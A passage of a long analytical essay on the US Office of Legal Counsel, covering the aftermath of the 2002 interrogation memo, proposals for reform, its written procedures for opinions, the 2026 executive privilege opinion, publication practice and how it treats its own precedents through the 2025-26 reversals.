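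Margolis downgraded the finding to "poor judgment", as the Government Accountability Project (2010) told a Senate committee, and he refused to let the investigators refer the cases to the bar. But he did not endorse the legal work. Mother Jones' *OPR* (2010) reported that he considered Yoo's intent a "close question". In a passage that Elephant Journal reprinted, he criticized the memorandum for "overstating the certainty of its conclusions".

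Margolis's reason for rejecting the misconduct findings is partly persuasive. OLC did not write down its working rules until 2005, and Margulies agrees that disbarment would have punished the two men without fair notice. But the outcome meant that OLC's lawyers could fail badly to give independent advice and face no formal penalty, and Ackerman thought future appointees would learn this from it. The Senate had confirmed Bybee as a federal appeals judge in March 2003, more than a year before the leak. Morrison emphasized informal penalties more and described Yoo as a virtual pariah among academics. Ackerman replied that Yoo had published 37 opinion pieces in three leading newspapers between 2006 and May 2011.

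### What failed and what worked

The evidence mostly suggests that the lawyers in the 2002 case already agreed with their client, rather than that they gave in to pressure. Margulies cites the law professor Norman Spaulding, who blames ideological allegiance rather than timidity. The law professor Yin also argues that neutral analysis gives way when subordinates share their superiors' ideology. Margolis wrote that Yoo's "own ideology and convictions" had clouded his view of his duty to his client.

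A lawyer in that position can sincerely believe his conclusion without having tested it on the merits. Protection from dismissal would not have prevented the failure of independent judgment in 2002, because Yoo could have written the same memorandum with tenure and would have been harder to remove.

The correction also began with independent judgment. Goldsmith worked for the same President as Bybee and Yoo and had no more job security than they did, yet he rejected their work. But the leak and the Abu Ghraib scandal made the memorandum hard to defend, so it is unclear whether a secret withdrawal would have lasted. The new opinion fixed the reasoning but left the approvals in place. The correction also depended on the President happening to appoint someone willing to make it.

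### The proposal for an executive tribunal

Ackerman did not want to rely on that kind of luck. He objected especially to the White House's private access to OLC. Agencies put their arguments in writing, but White House lawyers can telephone. Under President Clinton, Elena Kagan, then in the White House Counsel's office, made long calls to OLC's head, Walter Dellinger, to try to change his mind. If OLC still refuses, the President can turn to his own lawyers in the Counsel's office, which had five lawyers under Carter and 37 in 2010. Ackerman estimated that 24 of the 37 were available for general legal work, the same number as OLC had.

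Ackerman's remedy was a Supreme Executive Tribunal. Wittes (2011), in *Trevor Morrison on Bruce Ackerman*, quotes Morrison's description of it as nine "judges for the executive branch", whom the President would nominate and the Senate would confirm. OLC would become one of the parties, presenting briefs and oral arguments with no private calls to the judges. The tribunal could also hear from members of Congress who thought the President was breaking a statute. A President could not cite an election victory as a reason to discard settled readings of the Constitution. Ackerman accepted that a President might defy the tribunal, but officials who carried out the President's orders would then have to worry about losing their legal immunity, and he hoped this would make the President reconsider.

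Morrison called this "unwarranted alarmism". He considered the interrogation memoranda an exception in a long record of principled advice, and wanted fuller disclosure rather than a new court. By his count, about 13 percent of published OLC opinions over roughly a generation gave the White House a more or less clear "no". Ackerman expected the share to be even lower in secret opinions on national security, while Morrison pointed out that the count excludes refusals that never become written opinions. Nobody knows how many of the plans OLC reviewed were unlawful, so the figure is weak evidence of whether OLC refuses too rarely.

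The Libya decision soon gave both Morrison and Ackerman evidence for their views. Morrison observed that OLC had said no on a question of great importance to the White House, which Ackerman had claimed nobody could rely on the Office to do. But Obama then departed from the usual practice of deferring to OLC and went ahead on other lawyers' advice, a way around the Office that Ackerman had predicted.

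Margulies doubts that a tribunal would solve this. He expects Presidents to leave it unused, "like a stately mansion which no one can afford to maintain", and to take their questions to more pliable lawyers. Ackerman's plan partly answers this objection by letting members of Congress bring cases without the President's consent. But they could not bring a case about a program they had never heard of, and secrecy was a large part of the problem in 2002. Spaulding's more modest suggestion, that Congress limit the President's power to fire the head of OLC, would protect a future Bybee as much as a future Goldsmith.

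### From a formal office to informal groups

Ackerman and Morrison disagreed about how well OLC worked, but both discussed it mainly as the place where the executive branch settles its hardest legal questions. In *The Law Presidents Make* (2017), Daphna Renan, a law professor and former OLC lawyer, found that legal review had largely moved elsewhere. In the new arrangement, which she called "porous legalism", lawyers from several agencies worked out the answer together under White House direction, often mixing law with policy. OLC usually took part in these discussions, but it no longer decided the answer.

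She attributes the change to Presidents' interests. After Watergate, Carter and his Attorney General, Griffin Bell, gave up some control over individual legal answers to rebuild public trust in the presidency. Later Presidents had more reason to want that control back, because their policies depended increasingly on the legal powers of agencies. The opinions written after September 11 had also damaged OLC's reputation, which made its approval less useful. Efforts by Congress and the courts to make OLC disclose its opinions made asking for one less attractive.

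If Renan is right, reputation protects OLC only while a President needs the credibility it can provide. She and Bauer both associate the ideal of an insulated OLC with the Carter years, but Ackerman says Carter opened more of its senior posts to political appointees in that period. These accounts are compatible if Carter's administration promoted the ideal while shrinking the permanent staff who would have to defend it. Renan wrote that formal opinion-writing was "withering". The practice has survived, since OLC was still issuing formal opinions on major questions in 2026, but this does not show how many other questions were settled without one.

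### The second Trump administration

In February 2025, Goldsmith described in Executive Functions a sidelining of OLC that went further than Renan's informal groups. He thought the White House had largely stopped seeking detached legal advice. The White House press secretary said that White House Counsel David Warrington had approved a freeze on federal spending. Goldsmith wrote that OLC would normally have reviewed such an order and objected.

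Goldsmith also described how the administration chose its lawyers. Warrington, Attorney General Pam Bondi and Todd Blanche, who later succeeded her, had all represented Trump personally. Earlier Presidents had picked close associates too, as when John F. Kennedy made his brother Attorney General, but Goldsmith thought none had come close to Trump in hiring personal lawyers for top posts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top military lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, which Goldsmith saw partly as a warning to the lawyers who remained.

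On her first day in office, Bondi told Justice Department lawyers to "zealously advance, protect, and defend their client's interests" and not to deprive the President "of the benefit of his lawyers". Goldsmith considered this reasonable for lawyers in court but dangerous for those who advise on a plan before anyone carries it out. An executive order that month declared the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General controlling for every executive employee.

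Administration officials have defended lawyers who advance the President's agenda. Goldsmith quotes Mark Paoletta, general counsel of the White House budget office, who said in 2024 that too many lawyers in Trump's first term had "disagreed with the president and tried to thwart him". Paoletta wanted lawyers who were "as aggressive as possible" in helping the President. Russell Vought, the budget director, did not want Trump to lose time to fights "about whether something is legal". Hegseth said he wanted "sound constitutional advice" from lawyers who did not act as roadblocks.

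These remarks have a serious argument behind them. Voters elect the President, not the lawyers, and the President has final authority over legal interpretation within the executive branch. An overly cautious lawyer can block a lawful policy, and courts will almost never correct that mistake. Goldsmith himself accepts that some government lawyers read the law too restrictively, and that the President's authority over legal interpretation has a long history and considerable support in recent Supreme Court decisions. Morrison also thinks that a President may favor some approaches to the Constitution over others.

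This argument supports choosing lawyers who share the President's approach and making them justify every refusal, but not discouraging them from refusing at all. Vought complained that legal objections took up time, and a President would lose that time even if the objections were correct.

According to the October 2026 Washington Post profile quoted by Political Wire, OLC's later approvals of contested actions came "even as many experts question their legitimacy". OLC's lawyers may have sincerely concluded that those actions were lawful, perhaps because the administration had chosen people who already shared its view of presidential power. Or they may have feared losing their jobs or influence if they refused. We can't tell which is true from the approvals alone. Refusals would be better evidence, but OLC often keeps them confidential, because agencies might stop asking for early advice if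 their rejected plans became public.

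## The written rules for preparing and publishing opinions

Because OLC keeps many of its refusals confidential, outsiders have to judge it partly by the procedures it claims to follow. The Office described those procedures in its 2005 and 2010 memoranda, both written after a group of its former lawyers had published their own account of how it should work.

### How the texts changed

*Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* (Dellinger, Johnsen, Moss and colleagues, 2004) appeared on December 21, 2004, six months after the interrogation memorandum became public. It set out ten principles, mostly about what honest advice requires. All nineteen signatories had worked at OLC under President Clinton. They thought OLC should report every legal limit on the President, including limits that no court would enforce, because a President must obey the law even when he could get away with breaking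 it. They also wanted OLC to warn agencies whenever it was acting as an advocate, as it does when it helps the Solicitor General defend a statute in court, so that agencies wouldn't mistake its arguments for advice.

Steven Bradbury, then the Office's principal deputy, wrote the 2005 memorandum, which mostly describes the procedure for handling a request, from screening through drafting and review to filing. He told the lawyers to find the correct answer but did not repeat the earlier group's warning against advocacy.

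David Barron had signed the 2004 Principles as a former OLC lawyer. In his 2010 memorandum, he kept most of Bradbury's steps, often word for word, and put a statement of principles before them. Some of the statement's phrases, such as "accurate and honest appraisal of applicable law", come from the 2004 text.

| Subject | 2004 Principles | 2005 memorandum | 2010 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice covered | All of OLC's legal advice | Formal opinions | All advice, with detailed steps for formal opinions |
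| Lawful alternatives to a rejected plan | OLC should suggest them | No mention | OLC should suggest them |
| Sending drafts outside OLC | No mention | Usual practice | Unusual, mainly to check facts |
| Publication | The default, unless there are strong reasons against it | For opinions of wider interest, if confidentiality allows | The default for significant opinions, with broad exceptions |

The change in who sees drafts affects how much pressure OLC's lawyers face before they sign. Under Bradbury's rules, the offices of the Attorney General and Deputy Attorney General generally received a draft for comment, the White House Counsel sometimes received a copy for information, and the agency that had asked the question usually saw the draft too. These officials could correct factual mistakes, but they could also argue against an unwelcome conclusion before it was final. Barron ended the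 routine circulation but kept the factual check.

Barron also left out or weakened parts of the 2004 Principles. The signatories had wanted OLC's analysis to reflect the views of the current President as well as the traditions of the executive branch, but Barron kept only the traditions. He dropped their statement that publication policy should not vary much between administrations. They had also called for a public explanation, "absent the most compelling need for secrecy", whenever the executive branch disregards a statute it considers unconstitutional. Barron said only that timely publication was "especially important" in such cases.

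Christopher Schroeder, who also signed the 2004 Principles, later led the Office and added a footnote to Barron's memorandum in June 2022. The footnote updated the passage on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Congress had amended the act in 2016 to let agencies withhold a record only if the law prohibited disclosure or they reasonably foresaw harm to an interest that the act protects. Schroeder also promised that OLC would try to post opinions online "quickly and systematically", before anyone asked for them, but he did not change the drafting steps.

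The 2010 memorandum is probably still in force in late 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel still had it posted in November 2025, ten months into Trump's second term. But the Office can make unannounced changes to its internal instructions, and a posted memorandum is only weak evidence of what its lawyers do.

### One request, from question to file

Barron explained the purpose of only some of the steps in the 2010 memorandum. The mistakes the other steps could catch are fairly easy to see in the earlier imaginary dispute between two agencies over whether the targets of sanctions must first get notice.

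A deputy and a staff lawyer, called an attorney-adviser, first decide whether OLC should answer at all. The question should be concrete, which makes OLC less likely to announce a rule that gives the wrong answer in cases its lawyers never considered. For example, "What does due process require in sanctions programs?" would be too broad, and the agencies should instead ask whether they may freeze certain assets next month without notice. The question should also concern future action because, as the 2004 Principles observe, government lawyers face strong pressure to defend what the government has already done.

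The agencies then exchange their written arguments and replies. This can reveal missing facts and arguments that are convincing only until someone answers them. If the agency that asked the question agrees, OLC may consult other agencies with special expertise, which protects its generalists from misreading an unfamiliar field. Bradbury gave the example of asking the State Department about a treaty.

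The deputy and the attorney-adviser plan the research and write an early draft, which Barron recommended because drafting often exposes holes in the analysis. If both sanctions agencies had overlooked an important Supreme Court case, OLC would still have to address it.

A second deputy then reads the draft alongside the statutes, the main cases, OLC's earlier opinions and the agencies' memoranda, and can check whether the draft describes them fairly. A fresh reader may also notice a weak step that the drafters no longer see after weeks of work.

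The head of the Office, other deputies and any OLC lawyers with relevant expertise then carry out a final review, though not every deputy reads every opinion. They might catch a specialist's point that the drafters missed or a conflict with other advice the Office is giving. Afterward, paralegals check the citations.

The two deputies and the attorney-adviser sign a control sheet, which records who approved the opinion. The Office files it with the signed opinion, the original request and the agencies' memoranda. Without these records, later OLC lawyers might accidentally contradict the opinion or rely on it without knowing its factual assumptions.

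These steps should be good at catching careless mistakes. They are less likely to catch a mistake that everyone in the Office shares, because the reviewers all work for the same head and the same President. Outside criticism comes mainly from the agencies. Barron's rules don't require the White House Counsel, the Attorney General or the Justice Department's other senior offices to submit a detailed analysis with their questions. If the White House asks a question and no agency takes the other side, OLC may not receive a written argument from anyone.

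No court enforces these rules. Barron addressed the memorandum to the Office's own attorneys, and much of it describes what OLC "generally" does. Someone harmed by the sanctions could challenge them in court, but could not win by showing that a second deputy never read the opinion. Enforcement depends on the head of the Office, and on public criticism when outsiders can see that OLC has departed from the rules.

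### The August 2026 opinion on private advisers

OLC published an opinion on August 10, 2026 that fits badly with its rule against answering abstract questions. The opinion concerns executive privilege, which lets a President withhold some information from Congress, the courts and the public. The White House Counsel had asked whether a President could use the privilege to protect conversations with advisers outside the executive branch.

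In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026), T. Elliot Gaiser concluded that the privilege applies to a conversation with a private adviser if it relates to an official presidential decision, involves the President or his direct advisers, and is confidential. He defined private advisers to include state officials and employees of Congress and the courts, as well as private citizens.

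Gaiser argued mainly from the purpose of the privilege. He said that Presidents need frank advice, and that people outside government may be even more reluctant than officials to give it if publicity could hurt their own interests. He also gave examples of Presidents who had relied on outsiders, such as Grover Cleveland, who in 1895 took the banker J.P. Morgan's suggestion for dealing with a gold shortage at the Treasury. Gaiser cited a 1974 OLC opinion and a 2007 opinion by an acting Attorney General with similar conclusions. One objection was that private advisers are not the President's subordinates. He replied that this does not matter because the privilege belongs to the President.

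The White House Counsel had not named an adviser or a subject. Gaiser acknowledged this, assumed that the question concerned only official business, and noted that the answer for any particular conversation would depend on its facts. This left the hardest part undecided. If Congress subpoenaed a donor to the new White House ballroom and asked about a telephone call with the President, someone would have to decide whether the call concerned official business or a private matter, and Gaiser accepted that the line is not always clear. If the request had described a real call, he would have had to decide this himself.

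A critique in Executive Functions called the opinion "strange" because it answered an abstract question for no obviously useful purpose. The critics also accused OLC of exaggerating the law when Gaiser wrote that courts "have recognized" that the privilege covers private advisers. They said no court has decided the point. Jonathan Shaub, a law professor who once worked at OLC, also told KQ2 that no court had tested it directly.

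The main precedent is *In re Sealed Case* (1997), in which the federal appeals court in Washington extended the privilege to information that the President's chief advisers had sought and received from "others". The court did not say whether "others" included private citizens, but it said that judges should read the privilege as narrowly as they can while still protecting the confidentiality of the President's decisions. Gaiser cited the case repeatedly and listed some of its limits but did not mention that instruction. This omission is a more serious fault than answering an abstract question, because OLC's rules require it to address the significant arguments on all sides.

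In *Inquiry from Sen. Schiff and Colleagues to WHCO on OLC Executive Privilege* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff and nine other senators objected that the opinion did not arise from a disagreement between agencies. The objection is weak under the 2010 memorandum, which describes such a dispute as the most likely reason for a formal opinion but does not require a dispute. OLC had also issued general opinions before without a particular dispute to resolve.

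The opinion is harder to reconcile with OLC's practice of avoiding questions already headed for court. According to Executive Functions, the American Bar Association was suing federal officials and agencies over the administration's treatment of law firms, and had subpoenaed Boris Epshteyn, a personal lawyer and adviser to Trump. The Justice Department asked the court to block the subpoenas, partly on the basis of the same privilege. Barron's rules let OLC help the department's lawyers with their cases. But the 2004 Principles call for the Office to say when it is acting as an advocate, and Gaiser presented his opinion as ordinary legal advice.

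Gibson Dunn's *DOJ's Office of Legal Counsel Memo on Executive Privilege* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, supports a more favorable reading. The firm's lawyers point out that the basic claim dates from 1974 and 2007, and that Gaiser's contribution was to combine the earlier positions into a single framework. The White House could also reasonably want to know its legal position in advance, because Democrats were planning to subpoena companies and private citizens if they won control of Congress that November. Gaiser said he was recording the reasons for advice that OLC had already given, which the 2010 memorandum allows.

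Commentators disagreed about how much the opinion would matter. The critics in Executive Functions expected Democrats in Congress and the courts to give it no weight. They pointed out that the House had held Attorneys General under Obama and Biden in contempt despite Justice Department opinions supporting them. In Axios' *DOJ seeks to shield Trump advisers from Dem probes* (2026), Shaub said the opinion could be "a pretty significant weapon" against investigations of private parties.

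The Democrats won both chambers. On November 20, Trump ordered federal contractors to consult his administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Contractors who disobey could lose their contracts, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). In *A Rock and a Hard Place* (2026), lawyers at another firm, Sidley, connected the order to the August opinion and saw both as signs that the administration would assert the privilege broadly. This somewhat supports Shaub's prediction, although the threat to contractors comes from the order rather than from OLC.

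The order also shows the risk of a general answer. Gaiser's opinion covers conversations with the President or his direct advisers, while a typical contractor deals with an agency's staff. Other forms of executive privilege might protect some of those exchanges, but Gaiser did not decide whether they do. An official who remembers only that "executive privilege covers private advisers" could easily apply the opinion to communications that OLC never considered.

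### What the Office publishes

The Office posted Gaiser's opinion without a press release on the day he signed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo gives Trump playbook to shield outside advisers*. The Department of Justice lists several other opinions from August and September 2026 that went online within a day. The Office can be much slower, as it was with its 2021 opinion on the debt limit.

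After OLC issues an opinion, the lawyers who worked on it recommend whether to publish it. A committee then makes a preliminary decision, asks the official who requested the opinion and any affected agencies whether they object, and makes the final decision. The committee considers the opinion's importance to other agencies, its historical importance, and whether the question is likely to come up again. Barron required the committee to include at least one career attorney.

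Under the 2010 memorandum, the committee presumes that it should publish significant opinions "fully and promptly". In the 2005 memorandum, by contrast, Bradbury described most opinions as confidential advice and considered confidentiality especially important for opinions about the President's constitutional powers, including command of the armed forces. Courts are unlikely to review many of those opinions, so the public has the most to gain from reading them.

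Barron's exceptions are broad. OLC will not publish an opinion that would reveal sensitive national security information or interfere with law enforcement. It may also withhold one to protect the government's internal deliberations or attorney-client confidentiality. Almost every OLC opinion is legal advice to an official facing a decision, so this exception could cover nearly all of them. OLC promises not to withhold formally requested opinions merely to avoid embarrassment or hide possible mistakes in its reasoning, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it keeps that promise.

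A June 3, 2026 copy of the Office of Legal Counsel's online index lists 98 opinions from 1980. The average was about 86 a year for 1977 to 1982 and about 19 for 2005 to 2009. It fell to 8 for 2011 to 2015, just after Barron announced the presumption in favor of publication. The index lists only 2 opinions from 2023, the first full year after Schroeder promised to post opinions quickly and systematically. It lists 9 from 2024 and 15 from 2025.

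The public does not know how many opinions OLC wrote, so these figures do not prove that the office has become more secretive. Daphna Renan found that administrations had come to rely less on formal opinions, which would lower the number published even if OLC published all of them.

The counts for past years can also rise. The index listed 1,309 opinions in July 2017, according to the Department of Justice's *Reply Memorandum in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2017). By June 2026 it listed 1,440, an increase of 131. Only 110 of the opinions on the index date from 2017 or later, so at least 21 of the added opinions date from before 2017. OLC could make the figures much more useful by announcing how many formal opinions it signs each year, which would reveal almost nothing about their contents.

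### Lawsuits over "secret law"

Some critics call OLC's unpublished opinions "secret law". They argue that an opinion agencies have to follow works like law, so the public should be able to read it. They have sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts several kinds of records from disclosure, including privileged legal advice.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain an OLC opinion written for the FBI. It argued that the opinion was in effect a binding decision, since agencies customarily follow the advice they request from OLC. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government could keep the opinion secret even if it "describes the legal parameters of what the FBI is permitted to do". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

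Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, relied on a different part of the act, which requires agencies to publish certain legal documents without waiting for a request. The same appeals court ruled in 2017 that CREW could sue to enforce this requirement without first asking for specific records. CREW then sued again for all of OLC's formal opinions, including future ones.

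In its 2017 filing, the Department of Justice relied on the FBI ruling and objected that CREW had not identified any opinion that OLC was wrongly withholding. That is hard for outsiders to do, because they may not know that an unpublished opinion exists. CREW therefore asked for access to evidence, but the government's lawyers replied that it first had to allege enough facts to support its claim. They also argued that OLC publishes its privileged opinions as a matter of policy, and that its publication rules are separate from its duties under the act. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of CREW's suit in 2019. CREW had demanded every formal opinion, so a narrower claim might fare better.

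The government therefore tells agencies that OLC's advice is controlling and tells courts that it is a confidential step before a decision. Both descriptions can be accurate, since OLC tells the FBI what the law allows and the FBI then decides what to do. But the distinction does not help a person under investigation. If OLC has secretly approved a method of collecting phone records, agents could use it for years before anyone outside the government could dispute the legal reasoning.

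## How the Office treats its own precedents

An agency that has relied on an OLC opinion for years needs to know whether the Office will stand by it. In the 2010 memorandum, the Office told its lawyers to "ordinarily give great weight" to past opinions by the Office and by Attorneys General, and not to "lightly depart" from them, particularly when an opinion directly decided the question at hand. The Office had used nearly the same words in 2005. The 2010 memorandum also lets the Office reconsider or withdraw an opinion "in appropriate cases and through appropriate processes", but it does not specify which cases or processes are appropriate.

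### Why the rule conflicts with the best view

Lawyers can use an old opinion as evidence. If careful colleagues once studied a question and chose reading B, that is some reason to think B is correct. This use of precedent fits the best-view standard, but it doesn't require a separate rule, because a lawyer who finds the old opinion persuasive would follow it anyway. Such a rule changes the answer only when a lawyer has considered the old reasoning fairly and still thinks it is wrong. The Supreme Court has accepted this consequence of following its own precedents, a practice called stare decisis. It wrote that "[r]especting stare decisis means sticking to some wrong decisions," as quoted in *Stare Decisis in the Office of the Solicitor General* (Dreeben, 2021).

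Suppose a statute has two possible readings, and OLC's lawyers think there is a 60 percent chance that an old opinion chose the wrong one. They should abandon the opinion under the best-view standard alone, but they might keep it under the rule on precedent because they only slightly favor the other reading. Over 100 such questions, keeping every old opinion would leave the government with about 60 wrong answers, and abandoning them all would leave about 40, so stability would add about 20 mistakes. If the lawyers were 95 percent sure that each opinion was wrong, keeping them all would add about 90. Barron did not specify how sure the lawyers must be before they depart from an old opinion.

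### Morrison's case for keeping past opinions

According to Columbia Law School's *The Role of Precedent in the Office of Legal Counsel* (2010), Trevor Morrison examined all 1,191 OLC opinions then available to the public, dating from January 1977, when Jimmy Carter took office, to January 2010. He found that the Office rarely departs from its earlier opinions. The White House changed parties four times in those years, bringing in new OLC leaders who might have wanted to abandon their predecessors' opinions.

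The finding has more than one explanation. OLC's lawyers may have kept opinions they disliked out of respect for precedent, or they may have agreed with most of the Office's past opinions. Agencies may seldom have asked the Office to reconsider. Lawyers can also avoid an unwelcome precedent without overruling it, by explaining that the new facts are different. Because Morrison studied only public opinions, he could not measure how the Office treats its secret ones.

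He also argued that the Office *should* usually follow its past opinions, for reasons that Dehn (2010) summarizes and criticizes in *Institutional Advocacy, Constitutional Obligations, and Professional Responsibilities*. Following precedent, he argued, saves a small office from researching every question from scratch. It also gives the Office credibility, since officials have less reason to trust advice that changes whenever a new lawyer arrives. And it can preserve limits on the President as well as expansions of presidential power.

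Morrison thought precedent deserved special deference on questions of presidential power. Courts treat long-standing executive practice as evidence of what the Constitution means, and OLC's opinions help form that practice. If he is right, following precedent on these questions conflicts less with giving the best view of the law, because an opinion that Presidents have followed for decades may itself have become part of the law.

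He thought a new head of OLC should not abandon an opinion merely because they see the issue differently. But he allowed an exception that many judges would find strange, which is that the Office may sometimes depart from precedent to accommodate a new President's settled constitutional views, provided it discloses the change and still reaches its own conclusion. This makes some sense in an office that advises an elected President, though it means that an election can change what OLC calls the best view of the Constitution.

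### Dehn's objection

John Dehn taught at West Point and had spent almost 13 years as an Army lawyer. Army legal offices also keep files of past opinions and treat them as authoritative, but in his experience a simple legal error was usually enough to overrule one. A lawyer who wanted to forbid something an earlier opinion had allowed almost always needed approval from a more senior lawyer.

Dehn worries mainly that errors accumulate. If OLC's insider view tilts each opinion slightly toward the President, and later lawyers must build on those opinions, executive branch law will move further in the President's favor each time. Court decisions are almost always public and follow argument from opposing sides, which makes such a drift easier to notice and correct. Dehn also finds Morrison's reasoning about presidential practice "slightly circular", because an OLC opinion encourages Presidents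 to act in a certain way, and their actions then become evidence that the opinion was right.

He adds that government lawyers swear an oath to support the Constitution, and he thinks this obligation outweighs an office's interest in consistency. A lawyer who concludes in good faith, after careful study, that an old opinion is legally wrong might therefore be free, and perhaps even obligated, to overrule it.

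Making opinions easier to discard would help the Office correct a mistake like the 2002 interrogation memorandum, which Goldsmith withdrew in 2004. But the lawyers who make these corrections also work for the President. The same rule would let them discard opinions that limit the President just as easily, and the President will rarely ask them to discard permissive ones. Dehn concedes that he and Morrison may differ less in practice than in theory.

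### The Solicitor General's practice

The Solicitor General faces a similar choice when the government has already told the Supreme Court what it thinks a law means. Dreeben worked in that office under fourteen permanent and acting Solicitors General, and recalls that, with rare exceptions, the lawyers kept to past positions without discussing whether they should. Elena Kagan, who was Solicitor General before she joined the Court, said that "the bar should be high" for changing a position. Paul Clement, who held the post under George W. Bush, largely agreed.

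Dreeben disagrees with them. He argues that a Solicitor General who becomes convinced that an earlier position was wrong should presumptively tell the Court so, for four reasons:

- The office exercises executive power, and following precedent is a feature of judicial power.
- Solicitors General are political appointees, so people expect their views to change with administrations.
- Their briefs are advocacy rather than binding law, so nobody can reasonably rely on them as settled.
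- The Court will decide the question itself and benefits from hearing the government's honest view.

Only the first two reasons apply to OLC, and the second only in part, since the Office wants agencies to see its advice as more than the preference of its current head. Agencies rely on OLC's opinions because they must follow them and plan around them. Often no court will decide the question, which makes stability more valuable but also makes mistakes more harmful, because a bad opinion may stay in force until OLC withdraws it.

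Dreeben's conditions for reversing a position are useful for OLC even where his reasons are not. He would allow a reversal only after several layers of lawyers had studied the question and reached a clear conclusion. He suggests keeping the old position when the arguments are evenly balanced. In the earlier example, this would probably mean keeping the opinion at 60 percent and abandoning it at 95 percent.

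Dreeben also describes how the justices react to reversals. In a 2012 argument, Chief Justice John Roberts objected when the government attributed a new position to the Labor Secretary's "further reflection". Roberts said the real reason was that there was a new Secretary, and he called the government's explanation "a little disingenuous". In the first Trump administration's first full term at the Court, the Solicitor General reversed four major positions, usually explaining that the new administration had reconsidered. The justices hardly complained, and the government won all four cases. Dreeben suggests this may be because the justices don't mind a change if the government is candid about it.

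### Three reasons for a departure

OLC's own reversals are easier to judge if one asks what caused them. There are three main possibilities:

- A court changed the law after the Office wrote its opinion.
- The earlier reasoning was wrong. The lawyers missed a relevant provision, for example, or misread a case.
- New leaders read the same law differently, perhaps because they give less weight to a statute's purpose and more to its text.

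It can be hard to tell an error from a difference of opinion, since a lawyer with a new reading will naturally call the old one a mistake. A fairly good test is to imagine showing the objection to the lawyers who wrote the first opinion. If they would have to admit a mistake by their own standards, the earlier reasoning was wrong. If they would reply that they had considered the point and found it unconvincing, the change probably comes from the new leadership.

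The test works only if the Office explains itself. On January 15, 2009, five days before George W. Bush left office, OLC repudiated parts of several opinions in one memorandum. A Federalist Society paper notes that the Office often did so summarily, although it had previously overruled opinions only in full-length opinions. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary, the April 2009 notice that withdrew four CIA interrogation opinions stated only that they "no longer represent the views of the Office".

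### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

OLC has reversed at least six earlier positions since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Four of the reversing opinions have "Reconsidering" in their titles on the Office of Legal Counsel's *About the Office* page. The other two abandoned an earlier position without using that word.

| Date | Position that the Office abandoned | Main reason it gave |
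|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A President cannot abolish a national monument (1938) | The 1938 opinion was incorrect |
| July 2025 | Federal money may pay for travel to obtain an abortion (2022) | Errors in the earlier reasoning |
| December 2025 | Limits on immigrants' access to "means-tested" benefits cover only mandatory spending programs (Clinton era) | The plain text of the statute |
| December 2025 | The Department of Veterans Affairs may provide certain abortions (2022) | "Shallow" attention to the statute's text |
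| February 2026 | The Attorney General may set federal standards for lawyers in state death-penalty appeals (2009) | A Supreme Court decision in 2024 |
| September 2026 | Only the state agencies that run certain welfare programs must report immigrants (1998) | Errors in method and result |

The February 2026 opinion has the clearest legal cause. A federal statute speeds up federal courts' review of death sentences from states that provide competent lawyers for prisoners' later appeals. In 2009 OLC concluded that the Attorney General could require states to meet federal standards for those lawyers, including adequate pay. It relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 decision under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and OLC then concluded that the 2009 reading was "not the best".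 OLC could have left its 2009 opinion standing, as the Court did with its own earlier *Chevron* decisions. But the best-view standard gives OLC a good reason to reconsider an opinion that established only that a reading was reasonable.

The same decision may partly explain the change on welfare benefits. Under Clinton, two departments proposed to read "federal means-tested public benefit" narrowly, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Proposed Agency Interpretation of "Federal Means-Tested Public Benefit[s]"* called this a "permissible and legally binding construction." "Permissible" is a term from *Chevron*. But the Office's later lawyers also thought the plain text ruled out the narrow reading. Fishman (2025), in *Trump DOJ Undoes Clinton Sabotage of the 1996 Welfare Reform Law*, praised the new opinion on the website of the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favors lower immigration.

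OLC also departed from its precedent in January 2025, when it revised its test for who counts as an "officer" under the Constitution, but it did so in the last days of the Biden administration. Since OLC had set out the earlier test, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) on how an agency must appoint its in-house judges, so the revision was probably a response to a change in the case law.

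**National monuments.** The 1906 Antiquities Act lets a President declare ruins, landmarks and other objects on federal land national monuments, and reserve land to protect them. In 1938 Attorney General Homer Cummings advised Franklin Roosevelt that a President could not abolish a predecessor's monument. According to E&E News' *DOJ tells Trump he can wipe out national monuments*, Cummings reasoned that a designation was equivalent to an act of Congress, so only Congress could undo it.

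In 2025 the White House Counsel asked OLC whether Trump could revoke two California monuments that Biden had created, and whether the Office should disavow Cummings's opinion. Lanora Pettit, a deputy in the Office, answered in OLC's *Revocation of Prior Monument Designations* (2025): "We think that the President can, and we should." JURIST's *US DOJ claims Antiquities Act provides presidential power to revoke national monuments* reported her argument that the power to declare a monument includes the power to revoke it.

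Pettit relied partly on the statute's distinction between the "monument", which is the ruin or landmark, and the land around it, which is only a reserve. She thought the many commentators who wrote that no President ever abolished a monument had confused the two. President Taft, for example, reduced the reserve at the Navajo National Monument from 160 square miles to 360 acres. In her view, this revoked the protected status of any ruins left outside the new boundaries.

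That argument identifies a possible error in Cummings's reasoning. But Cummings already knew much of the history. He wrote that Presidents had "from time to time diminished" monuments, and he still concluded that they could not abolish one. Pettit mostly drew a different conclusion from similar evidence, which suggests a new reading more than a discovered mistake. In Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, a critic suspected that OLC was "perhaps rehabilitating itself with the White House". The opinion alone cannot show whether that was a motive. But OLC gave up an 87-year-old limit on the President when the White House asked it to, and Morrison hoped precedent would protect opinions that set such limits.

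The two 2025 abortion opinions are harder to reconcile with the rule on precedent because the positions they replaced were so recent. In September 2022 the Office concluded that the Hyde Amendment, which restricts federal spending on abortion, did not prevent the government from paying for travel to get an abortion. It reversed itself in July 2025. Also in September 2022, it issued an opinion on whether states could punish Veterans Affairs employees for providing certain abortions. In December 2025 it reconsidered whether the department had the authority to provide them at all.

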